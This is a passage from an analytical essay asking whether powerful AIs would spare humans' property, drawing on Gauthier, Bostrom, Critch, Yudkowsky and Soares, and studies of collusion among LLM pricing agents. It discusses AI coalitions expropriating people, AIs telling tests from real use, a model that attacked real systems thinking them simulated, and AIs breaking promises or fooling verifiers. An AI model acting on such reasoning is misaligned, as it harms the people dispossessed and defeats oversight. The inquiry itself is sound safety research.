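The strongest AIs may not expect anyone to overtake them. Assadi argues that they would still need the weaker ones, which might refuse to work after seeing humans dispossessed. Suppose the C models gain 10 units a year from trading with weaker AIs, and would gain 5 a year by taking what people own. A strike would deter them if it threatened more than half of that trade. But Filan points out that the C models could destroy the weaker AIs and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi replies that computers are easy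 to break, so AIs facing expropriation could destroy their own hardware first. He adds that small models may always be the cheapest way to do simple jobs, in which case the C models would just have to replace the ones they destroyed.

Dividing the proceeds could also set the AIs against each other. Barasz and colleagues list as an open problem how three programs that can read each other's code would share a fixed prize, which they lose unless a majority agrees on the split. Suppose three AIs of equal strength take 60 units from people. An equal split gives each 20, but any two could exclude the third and take 30 each. The excluded AI could then offer one of them 40 units to change sides and keep 20 for itself. Under any division, some pair could do better by switching to another, so an AI that joined a majority could not be sure of staying in it. The three might avoid this by committing to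 equal shares before they took anything, if they could make that commitment binding.

Fear of being next protects people only if seizing from them would set a precedent that made a later seizure easier. If a newer AI needed allies to rob East, an earlier seizure from people would help it, because each possible ally would expect the others to join. If the newer AI could rob East alone, it would need no precedent, and East would gain nothing from having spared people. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* similarly argues that small players have an interest in upholding a shared framework, but that the framework can collapse when one player grows nearly as large as the rest of the world.

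More AIs would make a majority harder to organise, but would also make it more likely that at least one breaks the rule. Filan imagines that each AI has a 0.5% chance of trying to expropriate people, and that the rule is hard to restore once broken. With 100 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would try is about 39%. The others might stop it, as Assadi hopes, but competition could gradually favour AIs that don't bother to intervene, as in Mohseni's model, where selfish versions spread.

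People's behaviour is a rough test of the argument. Filan points out that people go on killing pigs, although by Assadi's reasoning they should worry that AIs will one day treat them the same way. Assadi answers that animals do not follow a rule against killing either, and that most people have never thought about the example they might be setting for AIs. He adds that perhaps the argument should make him become vegetarian again. But not having thought about it cannot explain why, as Filan observes, most people who think about AI risk for a living are not vegetarians.

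Excluding one group from protection has sometimes, but not always, led to the exclusion of others. Assadi recalls Martin Niemöller, a German pastor who accepted discrimination against Jews until the Nazi regime turned on Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. The United States broke its treaties with the Cherokees in the 1830s, and Assadi argues that this hurt the United States because other tribes became less willing to negotiate. But those tribes were also excluded from the protection white landowners had. White landowners did not conclude that their own titles were in danger, and property law among them survived.

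The boundary of a racial contract could also move without disappearing. Mills describes how European groups whose whiteness others had questioned, such as the Irish, became full members while people of colour remained outside. The members of a pact among AIs might still be arguing about its boundary generations later, but that would be little comfort to the people facing the pact.

Assadi's best examples of restraint involve parties that already shared a legal system. Amazon is far more sophisticated than a beach ice cream seller, but it does not seize the seller's goods. The British colonists of Tasmania, by contrast, shared no legal system with the Tasmanians and destroyed their society almost completely. This supports bringing AIs into human property law early, while they still depend on it. However, a state stronger than Amazon also protects the ice cream seller.

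### What current systems do

Some current AI systems already hold back from harming each other in ways that cost people money. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pricing agents based on language models into simulated markets with only a few sellers. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), the aim was to find out whether the agents would collude without instructions to do so. The agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level, and Fish and colleagues found that concern about starting a price war was one cause.

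A simple market shows why concern about retaliation keeps prices high. Two sellers each pay $5 for an item and serve 100 buyers a week between them. At a price of $9, each sells 50 items and earns $200. A seller that cuts its price to $8 takes all the buyers and earns $300 that week. If the other retaliates and both prices fall to $6, each earns $50 a week. Cutting the price gains $100 once and loses $150 every week afterwards, so a patient seller keeps its price at $9. Together, the buyers pay $300 a week more than they would at $6.

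This has the structure of a closed agreement, since the sellers restrain themselves to avoid being hurt by each other and the buyers pay the higher prices. But the agents were setting prices for firms, so the profits would go to the firms' human owners. Buyers could also shop elsewhere or complain to a regulator. Small, seemingly harmless changes to the agents' instructions had a large effect on prices, which suggests that the agents had no settled policy of favouring one another. The high prices might not even count as predation by Gauthier's measure, because buyers who still choose to buy are better off than if the sellers did not exist.

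Agents can also divide a market among themselves, as language models did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) when deciding how much of several goods to produce. This is a little closer to East and West agreeing on who owns what, but the agents divided opportunities to sell and took nothing that buyers already owned.

Agents can end up charging high prices without having decided to act against anyone. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) isolates that decision by offering twelve language models tools for colluding, explicitly described as secret and unfair to the other participants. An agent that accepts joins its partner against the others, which would show that it was willing to take an unfair advantage. An agreement that excludes outsiders also requires its members to keep their word to one another when they could gain by cheating, and a model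 that readily cheats outsiders might cheat its partner as well.

Language models may also favour AI-written text without any agreement. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had models choose between items described by a person and items described by a language model. The models tended to choose the items described by AI. Human judges, who did not know who had written what, chose GPT-4's product descriptions only 28% of the time, so better writing probably doesn't explain the models' preference for those. The judges chose GPT-4's versions of scientific abstracts 60% of the time, so quality may explain part of the models' preference there.

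A reanalysis of the same data, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), detected no extra preference among models for their own text. The bias therefore looks more like a shared taste than loyalty to copies of themselves. Unlike a pact, a shared taste doesn't require AIs to recognise one another or expect something in return. People could still lose business because of it if AIs did much of the world's buying and hiring. They could avoid this by having an AI write for them, so the disadvantage would fall on those who wrote for themselves.

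## What else could restrain an AI that the proviso does not reach?

An AI that needs nobody might still leave people alone because it doubts its own strength, or because of how it expects similar or stronger agents to behave. People might also restrain it with something they put in place while it still depended on them, such as a treaty or a trained-in value. None of these requires people to be useful to the AI once it can dispossess them.

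### Doubt about its own strength

Suppose an AI holds 30 of 100 units and believes it can take the other 70 from people. It may have misjudged their defences, or the opportunity may be a trap that its developers set to see what it would do. It may also succeed, but later meet a stronger AI that treats it as it treated people. If any of these would cost it everything, and leaving people alone would keep its 30 units safe, it does better on average by holding back when the chance of at least one of them happening is above 70%.

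| AI's holdings out of 100 | Chance of disaster that would deter it |
|---|---|
| 30 | Over 70% |
| 80 | Over 20% |
| 98 | Over 2% |

Separate dangers add up. If the chances of a misjudgement, a trap and a stronger AI are 5%, 5% and 10%, the chance of at least one is about 19%, almost enough to deter an AI with 80 units.

The thresholds assume that twice as many resources are worth twice as much to the AI. Bostrom (2024) observes in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that human values are different, since we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. If the value of resources to an AI rose only with their square root, a 46% chance of disaster would deter it even when it held just 30 units.

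This is ordinary prudence, and it restrains an AI only while the AI is in doubt. An AI could spend ten years studying people's defences and then act. Fear of a trap also works less well on models that can tell tests from real use. It can backfire too, because an AI that thinks it is in a simulation may conclude that nobody real will get hurt. Mythos 5 often concluded this when it attacked real people's systems.

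### Stronger parties elsewhere

An AI that had taken over the Earth still could not be sure that nothing elsewhere in the universe was stronger. Bostrom uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever entities have the most power at the largest scale. They might be old alien civilizations, superintelligent AIs, gods, or, if our world is a simulation, whoever runs it. He thinks that such a host probably exists and that its members may share norms.

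Bostrom distinguishes prudential reasons to respect such norms from moral ones. Prudential reasons could motivate an AI that cared only about its own goals, because a simulator could switch it off for breaking the norms, or an alien civilization could arrive later and judge it by its record. To illustrate a moral reason, he imagines sharing a sleeping compartment on a train with passengers who want the window open. You may have reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to overrule them, but an indifferent AI would have no such reason.

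It is hard to know whether cosmic norms would protect people. Bostrom lists several ways the host might weigh its members' interests, including one vote per civilization, one vote per unit of energy, and more votes for the more powerful. Under the last two, people would count for very little. He also argues that it may be wrong to focus only on the welfare of humans and other life on Earth, so an AI that followed cosmic norms might sometimes have reason to overrule us. A simulator might also reward conquest instead of punishing it. If an AI had no evidence either way, the two possibilities would cancel out.

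The LessWrong post *what can we say about the cosmic host* argues that Bostrom needs better grounds for his assumptions about the motives of advanced AI and about different minds converging on similar views. Bostrom calls his paper a draft and uses it mainly to advise people on what kind of superintelligence to build. The paper gives a cautious AI something to worry about, but no clear rule against taking people's land.

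### What similar minds would do

An AI might have reason to cooperate even if nobody could ever punish or reward it. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself, the copy will almost certainly choose as you do, so if you cooperate, you can expect it to cooperate too, although you have not caused it to. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality. In *Good and Real* (2006), Gary Drescher used similar reasoning to defend a version of the golden rule. On his view, you have reason to treat others as you would want them to treat you, because your choice is linked to the choices of people who reason as you do.

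*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) extends the idea to civilizations too far apart to communicate. If the universe is large enough, it contains many agents who reason as we do but want different things. By taking their values into account, we make it more likely that they take ours into account.

In the LessWrong post *invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse wide*, Oesterheld explains that an agent may help someone who can never benefit it, because doing so makes it more likely that other agents in a similar position will help that agent. This could give even a self-sufficient AI a reason to spare people.

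Suppose an AI here wants to make crystals. In a distant galaxy, an AI that wants to make music has power over weak creatures who make crystals. If our AI leaves people 20 units, it loses 20 units' worth of crystals. If the music-making AI spares the crystal-makers, our AI gains 30 units' worth. Sparing people is worthwhile for our AI if it makes the other AI at least 67 percentage points more likely to spare the crystal-makers.

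The AI would have to count evidence about distant choices as a reason to act, which many decision theorists reject because nothing it does here can cause anything there. It would also have to care about crystals wherever they are. Bostrom points out that an AI that wants high reward for itself gains little when a distant AI with the same wish gets high reward. Even an AI that met both conditions might not spare people. To encourage the music-making AI, it could make some music, and it might give up less that way than by leaving people their land.

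The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of research on Oesterheld's idea lists later papers on cooperation between unequal parties and on whether our choices are analogous to those of AIs. The Center published Oesterheld's paper but no longer prioritizes research on the subject.

In *acausal normalcy*, Critch argues that distant civilizations would do better to agree on general norms than to arrange trades one by one. They could do this by writing down arguments about which norms everyone would support, without simulating each other. Critch cites Payor's lemma, a relative of Löb's theorem with a proof only a few lines long. Suppose civilizations will support a norm once they can prove that provable support for it would lead to actual support. The lemma implies that they do support it.

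The lemma would work equally well for a norm that let the strong take everything, so it doesn't determine which norm is adopted. To explain that, Critch relies on the idea that some norms are easier for very different minds to settle on. Many of these concern boundaries, such as cell membranes, fences and national borders. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. In one of Critch's examples, aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth. This norm would protect people better than Gauthier's proviso, which lets an AI take their ore without asking.

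But Critch strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey such norms, and warns that the norms alone will not save us from catastrophe. Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, asks why civilizations would adopt norms at all when they could merge their goals into one. Critch replies that they would first need norms about boundaries to agree on how to merge and how to keep out anyone who exaggerated their preferences. Dai also suggests that most of the distant parties may be AIs that escaped the control of civilizations like ours. Such AIs might have little interest in a norm against dispossessing their makers.

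### The policy it would have chosen earlier

An AI could also ask what policy it would have chosen before it knew whether it would be strong or weak. Suppose the strong side starts with 30 units and the weak side with 70, and an agent has an even chance of being on either side. If the strong seize everything, the agent gets 100 units or nothing. If they spare the weak, it gets 30 or 70. Both policies average 50 units, so an agent that valued every unit equally would have no preference. If it instead valued resources by their square root, seizing would average 5 and sparing about 6.9, so it would choose to spare the weak. But it would choose seizure if it had more than about a 65% chance of being strong.

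The answer therefore depends on how much the AI imagines forgetting. If it forgets everything about itself, it may choose to spare the weak, but if it forgets only the last month, it may still be 99% sure of being strong and choose to take what they have. Anyone who wants it to obey one of these earlier standpoints has to explain why that standpoint has authority over it and the other does not.

It is not enough to say that the AI would have agreed to spare people. Suppose a collector would once have paid an AI a billion dollars to become disposed to delete its records whenever it read the word "marzipan". Accepting would have been rational, but the collector never made the offer. When the AI reads the word today, it has no reason to delete anything. Consider a principle that would say otherwise:

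*If there is some situation in which it would be rational to become disposed to do A in circumstances Y, then it is rational to do A in circumstances Y.*

This principle would justify almost anything, from sparing people to robbing them, because we can imagine someone offering enough to make committing to almost any act worthwhile. Gauthier's theory has the same problem because its bargain is also hypothetical.

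Gauthier's ideal actor chooses from an impartial standpoint, but that choice gives a real AI no motive to comply. Supporters of an earlier standpoint therefore cannot show that theirs is special just by answering that it is impartial.

A commitment that an AI actually makes could also restrain it. If two AIs are about to compete and neither knows which will win, each has an ordinary reason to agree now that the winner will spare the loser, provided each can see that the other means it. This reasoning covers agreements they make from now on, so it does not oblige an AI that is already strong to honour an agreement it could have made with people but did not.

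Bostrom notes that some prudential reasons for following norms depend on uncertainty that may later disappear. A moral being might therefore prefer us to make certain choices while we are still uncertain. People could apply this to an AI by asking it to commit before it knows how strong it will become.

### Promises made while people can still refuse

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from their book's website, that such commitments would not hold. They imagine a young AI that cares nothing for people but that people could still shut down. People offer to let it grow into a superintelligence if it promises to later devote a large share of the universe's resources to a future they would consider wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to accept and then break its word.

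There are two reasons to doubt that an AI would keep a deal with humans. The first is that it would probably have no sense of honour. Keeping promises benefits people who will deal with each other again, but often only much later. People evolved a general distaste for cheating because that was easier to evolve than an instinct to cheat only when it was safe. Developers shape an AI differently, by making many small adjustments that improve its performance, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would produce the same distaste. The second reason is that once the AI was a superintelligence, nobody could punish it for breaking the deal.

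A follower of Gauthier could reply that the AI wants the deal, so it has reason to become a constrained maximizer. Yudkowsky and Soares grant, for the sake of argument, that the AI could bind itself, but they object that people could not tell whether it had done so. They compare people to someone buying a used car for $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 to the buyer if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so buying makes sense only if the chance that it works is above 80%. If dealers know that the buyer can't tell a working car from a broken one, they offer the broken ones. An AI might likewise keep its word only to those who could have caught it lying.

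The AI could offer to help people check what it will do later. But an AI that is not very intelligent may be wrong about this, and a very intelligent one may be able to fool them. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the mature AI may not treat its earlier promises as binding, much as most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four.

People might take the deal anyway if they were desperate. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a reckless developer is two months from building a rival superintelligence that would kill everyone and destroy the first AI too. Even a 5% chance that the first AI is honest then looks better than nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence looking back would see that desperate people would have released it whether or not it was going to help them, so it would have no reason to repay them. This suggests that the chance of honesty may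 be far below 5%, though it does not prove that the gamble is worse than certain death.

The same reasoning shows how a promise could restrain the AI. If people could predict what it would do as a superintelligence, and would release it only if it was going to keep its word, the AI would have to be one that keeps its word to get out. FairBot similarly cooperates only with programs it can prove will cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares think people are nowhere near being able to make such predictions, and evidence that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor supports their view.

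They accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. People could use this in exchanges that both sides complete while people still have leverage. For example, an AI might report flaws in its own safeguards this month in return for computing time next month. The contracts that Salib and Goldstein propose could work this way, but they would not secure anything the AI was due to hand over after it became stronger than people.

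People have sometimes kept promises after the other party lost its leverage. Yudkowsky and Soares mention European groups that mostly kept their treaties with Native American tribes, and rulers who generously rewarded foreign supporters. These cases show that a strong party can keep its word to a weak one when it has a motive other than fear or profit. Developers could try to give an AI such a motive.

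### Training an AI to bargain fairly

In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose building AI systems that act on the agreements the affected parties would reach under ideal conditions. Although they call their view contractualism, it is in one way closer to Gauthier's theory than to Scanlon's, because they define a contract as an agreement self-interested agents join for mutual benefit. They exclude agreements that rest on deception, manipulation or coercion.

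Working out an ideal agreement can take more time and computing power than an AI has. Levine and colleagues therefore suggest that it choose among methods of different cost, such as following a rule, simulating a negotiation, or asking real people to negotiate. They measure the benefit of an arrangement by multiplying together each party's gain over what it would have without cooperation. The AI should choose the method with the highest expected value of

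(gain of party 1 × gain of party 2 × …) − cost of the method.

The result depends on what counts as non-cooperation. In the earlier example, a dependent AI could seize a country's industry before bargaining. If it bargains honestly instead, each side gains 20, and the product of the gains is 400. If it seizes the industry first, cooperation then has more damage to undo, so each side gains 40 and the product is 1,600. An AI that measured gains from the position after the seizure would rate the second agreement four times as good as the first. Levine and colleagues could exclude the second agreement as coerced, but then the AI would need to have learned a non-predation proviso as well as the formula.

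They tested part of the proposal by prompting four existing models in different ways. The main test had 240 cases an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file belonging to a research colleague whom nobody can contact. Following the usual rule gave the right answer in the easy half of the cases, while in the hard half, breaking the rule would benefit everyone, including the person it protected. The researchers decided the right answers themselves.

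Models told to follow rules did well on easy cases and poorly on hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but wrote the longest answers. Models told to choose a method based on how unusual the case was and how much was at stake still did well, with more effort than the first group and less than the second.

This shows that models can work out when an owner would probably consent to someone breaking a rule. That skill could be dangerous in a very powerful AI, which might decide that farmers would have agreed to sell their land, pay them what it thought fair, and take the land without asking. Levine and colleagues say that real negotiation is particularly important in new situations that affect many parties, and an AI that followed this advice would ask the farmers first.

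*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) describes a more formal version, in which each affected party can give reasons for or against an action and the system weighs them. It judges one action at a time, which its authors list as a limitation. An AI that took 1% of people's remaining land each year might find each step easy to justify, but after 70 years people would have less than half the land they started with.

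### Testing whether models can reason like Gauthier

*MoReBench* (2025) tests how well models reason about moral dilemmas, whatever conclusion they reach. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each describes something a response should include or avoid, and has a weight that reflects its importance. Another model judges whether a response meets each criterion.

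A separate set of 150 examples tests whether models can apply a moral theory when told to, with 30 examples for each of five theories, including Gauthier's. The definition of his theory given to the models includes a non-predation proviso, because it requires bargainers to start "from positions they attained without disadvantaging others". This is stricter than Gauthier's own wording, which permits harm that doesn't benefit the person who causes it.

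| Theory | Average score of 14 models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant's theory of duty | 65.9 | – | – |
| Bentham's utilitarianism | 64.8 | – | – |
| Aristotle's virtue ethics | 58.0 | 27.9 | 74.7 |
| Gauthier's contractarianism | 56.7 | 27.3 | 72.2 |

For the fifth theory, Scanlon's contractualism, scores ranged from 41.3 to 72. Models were significantly worse at applying Gauthier's theory than Kant's or Bentham's, perhaps because their training data contained less about it. A score in the fifties may not mean poor reasoning, since essays that experts wrote as examples of high-quality reasoning scored only about 53 to 55 on the main dilemmas.

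Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that MoReBench underrates models. When asked to write criteria, as the experts had done, three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the experts' points. Their ordinary answers had scored 68 to 72. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the experts' criteria broke MoReBench's requirement that criteria be general enough to fit most good answers. Rewriting those criteria raised models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

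But writing criteria may be too easy a test, since a model with three billion parameters, tiny by current standards, covered 81% of the experts' points. Zhu and Lazar also used the main dilemmas, so they do not show how much the scores for Gauthier's theory would rise with better criteria.

Models seldom reason like Gauthier unless told to. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had three models work through moral questions in four steps, and used another model to estimate how much each step drew on each of the same five theories. Gauthier's theory was consistently among the least used and was not the leading theory at any step. The models usually mixed theories, and only about one response in six kept the same leading theory throughout.

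In a separate experiment on six OpenAI models, Huang and colleagues found that models matched the expected moral judgements 61% of the time when they could mix theories while reasoning step by step, compared with 53% when restricted to a single theory, averaged over the five theories. But responses that kept switching theories were 1.29 times as vulnerable to attempts to argue the model out of its answer. A developer who wanted an AI to keep a rule against predation under pressure would have to balance this vulnerability against the closer match with expected judgements.

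All these tests measure whether a model can reason about a rule. A model could do that well and still break the rule when keeping it would put the model at a disadvantage.

### A value is not a bargain

Suppose training succeeds and an AI leaves people's 70 units alone because it objects to taking them. It would hold back even if it neither needed nor feared anyone. It would also have a reason to keep this value when it redesigned itself, since a version without it might rob people. An AI that followed the proviso only for profit would have no such reason once the profit ended.

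This would not vindicate Gauthier. He tried to show that agents have reason to keep the proviso whatever their desires, whereas this AI would keep it because its developers had changed what it wanted. If they had trained it to avoid the colour green instead, it would have had just as good a reason to do that. Bargaining could still explain why an AI that needed people's permission to grow had accepted the training. But once it no longer needed their permission, it would keep the proviso because of the value it had acquired in training rather than the deal.

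Training might also give an AI a distorted version of the value. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI trained to keep deals would end up wanting something that resembles deal-keeping only as ice cream resembles the food people evolved to seek. An AI trained to respect property might come to care about keeping ownership records tidy, and could satisfy that aim by transferring every title to itself.

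Developers who could train the value reliably would have little reason to choose Gauthier's version of the rule. He kept it weak so that self-interested agents would accept it, but developers would not need to persuade the AI that a rule served its interests. They could add the missing proportionality test, protect the land and ore that people already use, and require the AI to ask before taking anything.
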